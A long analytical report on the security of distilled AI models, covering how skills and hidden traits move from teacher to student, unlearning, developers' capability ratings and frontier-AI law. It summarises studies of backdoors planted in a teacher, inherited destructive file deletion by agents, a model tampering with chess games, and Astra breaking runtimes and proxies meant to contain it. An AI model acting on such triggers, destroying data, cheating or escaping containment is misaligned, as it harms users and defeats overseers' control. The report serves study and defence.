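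Benchmarks have the same weakness. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a score on one measure can't establish that a student kept an ability the measure doesn't cover. A student may have lost a useful skill, or kept a harmful one, without anyone noticing.

Direct tests of harmful skills are rare, but there is some evidence on computer security. In *CyberForge* (2026), students trained on records of a teacher working through security tasks. The student improved in all six teacher-student pairs, by between 3.3 and 14.7 points on the security benchmark SEC-bench. In the pair with the largest gain, training on 1,194 records from GPT-5.4-mini raised Google's Gemma 4 31B from 58.0 to 72.7 per cent, within 1.3 points of the teacher. After training, the set of tasks each student could solve was more like its own teacher's, though the 31B student also solved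 ten tasks that neither it nor its teacher had solved before.

This student already knew a lot about security, and GPT-5.4-mini is far from the strongest model available. Gemma also improved when it trained on its own successful records, so some of the gain came from practice on good examples rather than from a stronger teacher. Still, training on about a thousand records brought a student almost level with its teacher in a narrow and dangerous field.

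Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be an example of a model trained without those records. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it did much worse than leading American models at exploiting vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain this, because Anthropic's safety classifiers block advanced offensive requests, which keeps the answers out of any dataset built from Claude's responses. This is the outlet's interpretation, and Moonshot may instead have used its computing power for other skills. If the explanation is right, an in-house team that queries the teacher without those classifiers would not have this accidental protection.

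For biology, the closest available evidence comes from an attempt to keep the skill out of the student.

### Removing a skill before distillation

Developers can train a model to suppress a skill, which researchers call unlearning, but a few steps of fine-tuning usually bring the skill back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues found that distilling the suppressed model into a fresh network removes much more of the skill than suppression alone.

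Researchers first tested how much a model's outputs reveal about what is in its weights. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean, it recovered the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. But when a network with random starting weights copied the same probabilities, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Before the Korean fine-tuning, this network and the bilingual model produced nearly the same outputs, so the leftover ability must have been in the bilingual model's weights.

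A company can't normally train a perfect "English-only" version of its frontier model, so the team replaced it with a model suppressed by standard unlearning. One method minimises

L = L(retain) − L(forget)

where the two terms are the losses on text the model should and shouldn't handle well. Another method pushes the model's predictions on unwanted text towards giving every token the same probability. The team then distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialised network of the same size, using forward KL. They did this for Korean and for arithmetic, where the model had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. In both domains, the student relearned the skill more slowly than its suppressed teacher, even at the learning rate that suited the attacker best. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model that had never seen the skill.

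The team didn't have to remove the Korean text before distillation, because the student trains on the teacher's probabilities instead of the actual next token, and a suppressed teacher's probabilities reveal little about Korean. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3s, the student learned a skill from the teacher that was absent from the data. In both experiments the student learned what the teacher's probabilities conveyed, so a company that wants to control what a student learns should change the teacher as well as filter the data. It would also have to avoid mixing in ordinary next-token training on unfiltered text, which would teach the student the skill directly.

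### The cost and scale of the method

Training a fresh student takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) θ(suppressed) + α β × noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 combined with a random draw of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. More damage makes the model more resistant to relearning but requires more training to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pre-training data. A company that already plans to distil a student from random weights would only have to add the unlearning step.

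The more realistic test gave weaker results. The team applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B and tested the model's skills in biology and computer security with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, but the model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between safety and usefulness. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the original training data. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that a full repair would solve the problem in a model of this size, let alone in a frontier model.

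Korean is also much easier to separate from English than offensive security is from defensive security, because a model has to be able to find a vulnerability to repair it. If unlearning offensive skills also damages defensive ones, the company may not want the resulting student.

Even when the method works perfectly, the student can learn the skill as easily as any model that never had it, so a thief with suitable data and enough computing power can still teach it to the student. This is another reason to include fine-tuning in the tests before release, since ordinary questions would not distinguish a skill the student lacks from one it has but does not show.

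The method works well with the separation between teams, because the group that guards the teacher can make a suppressed copy and give the distillation team an interface to only that copy.

### Traits from lists of numbers

Choosing what the teacher shows would be enough if students learned only what their training data appears to contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that they sometimes learn more. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give a step-by-step account of the experiment:

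1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Software discards every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the same model trains on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction.
5. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal.

In one of their tests with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. A Llama 3.1 8B student trained on the same lists named cats in only a few per cent of its answers. Cloud and colleagues had also found that the effect largely disappeared when the student and teacher came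 from different base models.

### The role of shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a common origin matters. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and one small training step on the trait changes the teacher's weights by Δ. The teacher's outputs on an unrelated input then change by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

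η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · (η Jᵀ J Δ) = η ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Since Δ was a step that reduced the loss on the trait, the student's step also reduces it, unless the outputs show no trace of the teacher's change.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, and its output is y = a + 2b. Training on the trait raises the teacher's a to 0.1, so its output becomes 0.1. Training a student to match this output, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises its a by 0.01 and its b by 0.02. The student's a moves in the same direction as the teacher's, although the student was trained only on y. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait, so the theorem doesn't apply.

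The guarantee covers only one training step near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it may fail over a long training run, or when the teacher has moved far from where it began. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on handwritten digits. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three that meant nothing. The teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten. The student started from the same weights and learned to match only the three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. The student then classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

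At each step, the researchers compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way in 78 per cent of steps. Removing the shared component reduced accuracy to 10 per cent, but the student still matched the three meaningless outputs just as well. This could work as a defence, but a company would have to know the unwanted trait in advance to calculate what to remove.

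### How fragile the effect is

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces the computing resources needed by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The addition is the product of two narrow matrices, whose width is called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context: the student that named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers did so in only 12.9 per cent when the researchers left out the standard instruction used in its training. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an unstable by-product of LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this conclusion, since training all the weights did not transfer the trait in any of its three models.

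Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a counterexample when they transferred a preference by training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They also showed that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. The table covers students trained on number lists. The middle column shows how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparable student of an unbiased teacher did, and the last column shows the typical gain in those cases.

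| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A common origin therefore greatly increases the risk that a student inherits its teacher's traits, but some risk remains without one. Earlier research summarised in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* suggests that ordinary prose carries traits between model families more readily than numbers do.

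Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, which transferred the preference with less training than number lists did. Keeping only the probabilities of the teacher's most likely tokens didn't prevent the transfer, and keeping between 5 and 30 tokens made it stronger than keeping them all, so storing fewer probabilities doesn't filter out hidden traits. Removing animal names from the teacher's probabilities sharply reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it.

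### Abilities and backdoors in unrelated data

A fondness for cats is harmless, and a short instruction can produce it in almost any model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated traits could pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. In all four cases below, the student started as a copy of the teacher's base model.

| Trait | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student |
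|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a phrase | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% correct | 59.8% correct |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 90,000 number lists, with probabilities | 95.5% of such prompts | 23.5% of such prompts |
| Cheating at chess by tampering with the game | 100,000 number lists, with probabilities | Nearly every game | 58.3% of games |
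| Predicting the outputs of a small random network | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers, with probabilities | 92% of variance explained | 38% of variance explained |

Before this training, the student counted letters correctly 27.3 per cent of the time and tried to cheat in 10.9 per cent of games. It could not perform the network task at all, so it gained a new ability from unrelated text. That gain is modest, because a straight-line formula already explains 27 per cent of the variance. Students never matched their teachers, and the researchers had tuned parts of the training in unusual ways that strengthened the effect. A student from a different model family, Nvidia's Nemotron, did not improve at counting letters.

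Students inherited much less from the teacher's text than from its probabilities. On the network task, a student that trained on text learned the answer format but explained none of the variance. The French habit did pass through text alone, but the student needed 50 times as many number lists and answered at most 17.0 per cent of the relevant prompts in French. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for teachers that refuse requests containing a secret trigger. Students copied little of this behaviour from the teacher's text and substantially more from its logits. A logit interface protects the weights well, but it also makes the student more likely to inherit a hidden trait than text alone would.

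### How a compromised teacher affects its students

An insider or intruder who can alter the teacher could plant a backdoor, which is a habit that appears only in response to a trigger, and distillation could spread it to every student the company makes. Limits on output don't help, because only the data the company meant to export has to leave the security boundary. A teacher can also have harmful traits that nobody planted. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student will inherit its teacher's biases even if the distillation text is unbiased.

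In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested this on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to delete files and accounts when milder options were available. The teacher then completed 400 safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers discarded every record that contained a deletion tool or a word resembling "delete", "remove", "wipe" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, this student chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model.

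The result varied widely between three training runs, from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent. Distillation made students somewhat more destructive even when the teacher had no destructive habit. When agents could investigate before acting, this general effect disappeared, but the habit inherited from a destructive teacher remained. In those longer tests, 33.9 per cent of the student's attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4 per cent for the original model. The habit also passed in both directions between Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, with increases of 13.0 and 14.8 points.

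Dang and colleagues had a language model audit each record individually, but this didn't prevent the transfer either. The filter itself may have left a pattern by removing certain records and keeping others. An auditor that reads one record at a time can't see a pattern that exists only across the whole dataset.

Reasoning traces can also carry attitudes. In *Imprinting* (2026), teachers with different attitudes to human safety answered the same reasoning questions. The student of a teacher that accepted harm also accepted risks to people in its own decisions, while the student of a cautious teacher chose the safer option. Checking that every answer is correct, as DeepSeek did for R1's students, would not have distinguished the two datasets.

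### Which pipelines are most exposed

A student that shares its teacher's origin is more likely to inherit hidden traits, although the shared origin can also make training cheaper and more stable. Nvidia's pruned students are probably the most exposed, because they start with the teacher's own weights. If somebody planted a backdoor in the teacher, or suppressed a dangerous skill without removing it, much of that backdoor or skill could survive pruning. Nobody seems to have tested this on a pruned model, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest that removing a suppressed skill would require heavy damage to the weights, followed by a long repair.

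A student that starts from random weights or another company's model is less likely to pick up traits that aren't visible in the training data. It can still learn anything that is visible there, and a student built on another company's model also inherits that model's knowledge and possibly its flaws. DeepSeek's students began as Qwen and Llama models, so making R1 unlearn a skill would not have removed it from students that already had it.

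The company also needs to be able to trace a student back to a sound teacher. It should record which version of the teacher produced each dataset, restrict who can change that version, and keep an older copy for comparison. If it later finds that somebody tampered with the teacher, it can identify the affected students and retrain them. Testing the students is necessary but can't replace these records. The students in the backdoor experiment never answered in French when the prompt contained a man's name or no name, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could easily have passed them as normal.

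## How companies and New York law classify smaller models

Experiments on small models don't show how much protection a particular student model needs. OpenAI and Anthropic decide this by testing each smaller model for dangerous skills and rating the result. The rating is sometimes lower than the larger model's and sometimes the same. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that instead classified some distilled models as frontier models based on how their developers had made them. The state removed that clause in March 2026, before the law took effect.

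### How a risk level changes the protection of weights

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds for each. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must also cover development. A distillation team uses the teacher inside the company, often before release, so the Critical level affects its work most.

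In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company imposed stricter controls before it had settled the rating. These included encrypting the weights and restricting network access, and the company paused any work on Astra that didn't comply.

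OpenAI published the final rating in September in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and described encryption and tighter access controls for its checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights. These measures would barely affect a distillation team that works through an interface, but a pruning job would need permission to load a checkpoint. OpenAI applies the measures to "Astra-based models", a phrase that certainly covers a fine-tuned copy of Astra but might not cover a smaller model that learned only from Astra's outputs.

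Anthropic used a different scale in 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard, a set of safety and security measures that became stricter as the model's capabilities increased, so ASL-3 required better protection than ASL-2. Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the new version puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports on its whole range of models and a system card for each new one.

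### What the developers decided

The table lists the levels the two companies gave to larger and smaller models released close together.

| Date of the smaller model's rating | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: ASL-3 | Claude Haiku 4.5: ASL-2 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: High in cyber and biology | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna: High in both |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: Critical in cyber, High in biology | GPT-6 Sol and Luna: High in both |
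| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: Critical in cyber, High in biology and self-improvement | GPT-6.2 Sol: Critical in cyber, High in biology |

OpenAI gave the name Sol to the flagship of its GPT-5.6 family, but in the GPT-6 family Sol is the cheaper alternative to Astra.

None of these ratings depends on whether the developer distilled the smaller model. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Sol and Luna "use the same types of data and training" as Astra, and its description of that training doesn't mention distillation. The section on Haiku 4.5's training doesn't mention it either, although it lists data that Anthropic generated internally. The pairs therefore show how companies treat smaller models in the same family, which may or may not have been distilled from the larger ones. Google, by contrast, states that it distilled Gemini 2.5 Flash.

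### How Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5

Anthropic ran "rule-out" evaluations on Haiku 4.5 to check that it didn't need the next level of protection. The model's *System Card* (2025) compares it mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that Anthropic had released at ASL-2.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions (VCT) | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
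| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Security challenges solved | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Hard software engineering problems | 36.6% | 36.7% |

The coding score was well below 50 per cent, Anthropic's ASL-3 checkpoint for autonomy. The policy set no threshold for cyber skills at any level, so there was none to compare the security score against.

The biology results are more mixed. Haiku did better than Sonnet 4 on the first virology task and came closer to Claude Opus 4.1, an ASL-3 model that scored 0.85. On the second task it did far worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic took this as a sign that Haiku could not reliably design genetic sequences, and judged that the results as a whole ruled out ASL-3. Haiku also came close to the larger Sonnet 4.5 in a test of evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. It scored 0.94 to Sonnet 4.5's 0.97 on one of the test's five criteria,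 and 0.50 to 0.42 on another.

Anthropic used only automated tests, with no human trials and no expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get dangerous help from the model). It had given earlier models to government testers before release, but didn't do so with Haiku because it didn't consider Haiku a frontier model. This saves a great deal of work, but leaves thinner evidence for the lower level than a larger model would need. Anthropic did strengthen the evidence by also testing versions trained without the usual refusals, and it reported the version that scored highest on most tests. Those versions are the right ones to test because someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals.

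### The GPT-6 family's scores

OpenAI published much more about GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which it added to Astra's system card on 22 September. The first four rows of the table below are cybersecurity tests, and the last three cover biology.

| Test | Threshold for High | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | None given | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
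| The same for flaws disclosed in June to August 2026 | None given | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Finding flaws in JavaScript engines | None given | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| Breaking software like that used in OpenAI's own systems | None given | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |
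| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |

How dangerous Sol looks compared with Astra depends heavily on the test. Sol scores about four-fifths as high as Astra on the old flaws but only about a sixth as high on the recent ones, where Luna failed every challenge. OpenAI suspects that the models remembered some of the old flaws from their training data. In one case, Astra failed to use the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it remembered. The recent flaws became public after Astra's training data ended, so they are a better guide to what a thief could do with the model.

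The three models are much closer together in biology. Luna, the cheapest, scored more than twice the 22.1 per cent that virologists averaged on the virology questions, and all three models passed the same two of the table's three thresholds. The gap may be wider than it looks, because Astra refused more of the biology questions than earlier models had. Counting its refusals as successes raises its virology score to 63.1 per cent, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether the figures for Sol and Luna are adjusted in the same way. Even so, the smaller models in this family were not safe in biology just because they were weaker at hacking.

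OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol four further tests for the Critical level in biology, and it passed none of them. Sol scored slightly higher than Astra on two, predicting how well virus shells assemble and how well coronaviruses enter cells. OpenAI didn't give Luna these tests, reasoning that they were unnecessary because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself under the Critical level, on every test for the High level. This assumes that a model that is weaker on one set of biology tests will be weaker on another. Haiku's results on the two virology tasks show that the assumption can be wrong, but this probably made no difference for Luna, because the models with published results were all far from the Critical thresholds.

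OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged both smaller models to be below Critical in cybersecurity. The company gave them the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6, not the new ones it had built for Astra. This is the clearest case of a developer testing smaller versions of a frontier model and giving them less protection than the frontier model itself.

An outside test supports the distinction OpenAI drew. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, so the success rates overstate the models' abilities. AISI's published comparison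 doesn't include GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI found that model's cyber skills comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Astra broke four of five runtimes (the programs that execute code) and one of three proxies that control outgoing traffic, in software like OpenAI's own. Neither Sol nor Luna broke any of the proxies. OpenAI notes that its security doesn't depend on these components alone. Still, Astra's results affect where a company can run it, since a company that runs such a teacher over a large dataset has to contain the teacher as well as keep thieves out.

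### How quickly the smaller models caught up

GPT-6 Sol was roughly as capable at hacking as the model that had been OpenAI's flagship 75 days earlier. An upgraded version, GPT-6.1 Sol, followed within weeks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that it matched GPT-6 Astra on a software engineering benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. That is a general benchmark, so the result doesn't establish how good GPT-6.1 Sol is at hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol after deciding, over safety concerns, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the larger model of the same generation.

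OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to the card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and OpenAI applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both. Their ratings differ only in that GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High in self-improvement. A smaller sibling thus reached the Critical level 75 days after OpenAI released its first Critical model.

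A company that plans cheaper security for its distilled models will therefore probably outgrow it within a few months. An enclave that takes a year to build for one flagship model might have to hold several models by the time it opens.

Models rated at the same level can have different safeguards. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in both fields but adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities.

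Anthropic's recent smaller models are harder to place on a scale because the new policy relies less on levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, reports separate tests of the model under the policy and concludes that it doesn't advance the company's capability frontier beyond the larger Opus and Mythos models. The security team can infer that Sonnet 5 adds no new kind of danger to the range, but not whether its weights could have weaker protection than those of the larger models. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes Sonnet 5.5, released in September, as a faster and cheaper complement to Claude Opus 5.5.

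### The case for the teacher's level of protection

A company could ignore all these scores and guard every student as closely as its teacher. One reason to do so is that students have smaller files, which are easier to steal, and are cheaper to run. On one scientific benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $5.47 per task and GPT-6 Astra cost $23.80. These are OpenAI's prices, so they are only a rough guide to what a thief would spend.

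Low running costs can partly make up for weaker skills. Suppose a student succeeds at 5.5 per cent of its attempts to exploit a recent flaw, as GPT-6 Sol did at best, and costs a fifth as much per attempt as a teacher that succeeds at 31.5 per cent. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)⁵ = 0.25

This is not far below the teacher's chance with one attempt for the same money. A student that fails to exploit a flaw once will often fail again, so 25 per cent is too high. But a thief can move on to easier flaws.

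Tests can also miss skills. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, since more fine-tuning or better prompting could bring out abilities that the tests missed. Smaller models also get fewer tests, as Haiku and Luna did. A thief can spend months on fine-tuning, and Lee and colleagues showed that a model can quickly relearn a skill its developer had only suppressed.

### The case for measured capability

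Weights are best protected when few machines hold them and little data leaves those machines. Companies make small models to serve huge numbers of people, which requires many machines and a lot of output. In August, for instance, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users a new default model as part of an update, and it rated both models in that update High.

RAND's example limit for SL4 is already too tight for a popular chatbot running on a 1-terabyte teacher, and it is far tighter for a small model. With a 70-gigabyte student, a service that gave 100 million answers a day would need about 22,000 copies of the weights. No company would sell a cheap model that way, and so many copies would defeat the purpose of the limit. If the rule were strict enough, companies would either stop releasing small models or stop following it. They couldn't follow it at all for students that run on phones.

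Whether a model was distilled from another is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Luna exploited none of the recent flaws, whatever its relationship to Astra. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training can match distillation, so a rule based on distillation could treat two equally dangerous models differently. It would also encourage companies to be vague about their training, which their system cards already describe vaguely.

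Measured capability is the better basis for protecting a released model, but the teacher's security level is a sensible starting point until the tests are finished. A student in training is stored on a limited number of machines and serves no customers, so strict protection adds relatively little burden at that stage. The company can lower the level once it has tested the student without refusals and after fine-tuning on the dangerous skill. OpenAI did much the same with Astra. A student made by pruning the teacher's weights needs an extra check, because its file may help a thief rebuild the teacher even if the student can do little harm.

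Companies also set their thresholds in different places, so the same student model could get different protection depending on which company trained it. Haiku's score of 0.32 on the virology questions would narrowly exceed OpenAI's 31 per cent threshold on what appears to be the same test. Anthropic weighed the score with other results and kept Haiku at the lower of its two levels. However, the companies may have run the questions differently, and OpenAI doesn't decide on one test alone either.

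### New York's distillation clause

According to a client alert on JD Supra, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined two kinds of frontier model. The first took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The second was made by applying knowledge distillation to a model of the first kind, at a computing cost of more than $5 million. Distillation meant using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, so training on the larger model's text alone counted.

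The $5 million threshold would have excluded most of the cheap methods. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, $5 million buys 2.5 million GPU-hours. Nvidia's compression of a 120B model for Bolt used about 8,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $16,000. Alibaba's on-policy distillation of a small Qwen3 model used 1,800 GPU-hours, or $3,600. The clause would not have covered either run, even if the teacher were a frontier model, unless the law also counted the cost of the student's earlier training.

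Distillation in pre-training could have exceeded the threshold. A rule of thumb is that training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, so training a 70B student on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, this comes to about 4.4 million GPU-hours, or nearly $9 million. The clause would therefore have applied only to large students with long training runs and capabilities "similar" to the teacher's. GPT-6 Sol got four-fifths of Astra's score on one hacking test and a sixth on another, so it would have been hard to say whether the two were similar.

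The final law omits the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". That objection fits a definition based on similar capabilities, although the quoted passage doesn't mention distillation. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

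Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost threshold. A student model now counts as a frontier model only if it meets the remaining computing-based test itself. The heaviest duties originally applied to companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in total. Under the amendments, they apply to frontier developers whose annual revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million, a change that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also describes.

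The loss of the clause may matter little in practice for OpenAI or Anthropic, because their largest models make them frontier developers anyway and they already test the smaller ones. It matters more for a company that distils someone else's frontier model and stays below 10²⁶ operations itself. The old text could have covered such a company if it spent enough, but under the new text it isn't a frontier developer. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act and might clarify how to count operations, but restoring the clause would probably take new legislation.

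### How California and the EU count computing

The amended definition follows California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California counts the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. The teacher's training would therefore probably count towards the total for a pruned student, which is a changed version of its teacher, but not for a student that starts with random weights. The definition doesn't mention the computing that a teacher uses to produce training data.

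The result works fairly well for security, because pruned students are the ones that contain altered copies of the teacher's parameters. California also requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, but lets them choose the level of security.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to counting the teacher model's computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, counts the computation used to generate synthetic data toward that total. Providers must protect these models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

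The 70B student's own training takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters first reads all 15 trillion tokens to compute probabilities for the student. At 2 operations per parameter per token, that takes another 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If regulators accept stored probabilities as synthetic data, the student's total is 1.23 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold but still far below 10²⁶.

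A dataset of reasoning traces would add little to the total. If the same teacher wrote 4.3 billion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for R1's students, it would add about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the student's own training. Yet a dataset of that size was enough to turn small open models into strong reasoners. A count of operations, even one that includes the teacher's, therefore barely reflects the kind of distillation that transfers skills with the least compute.
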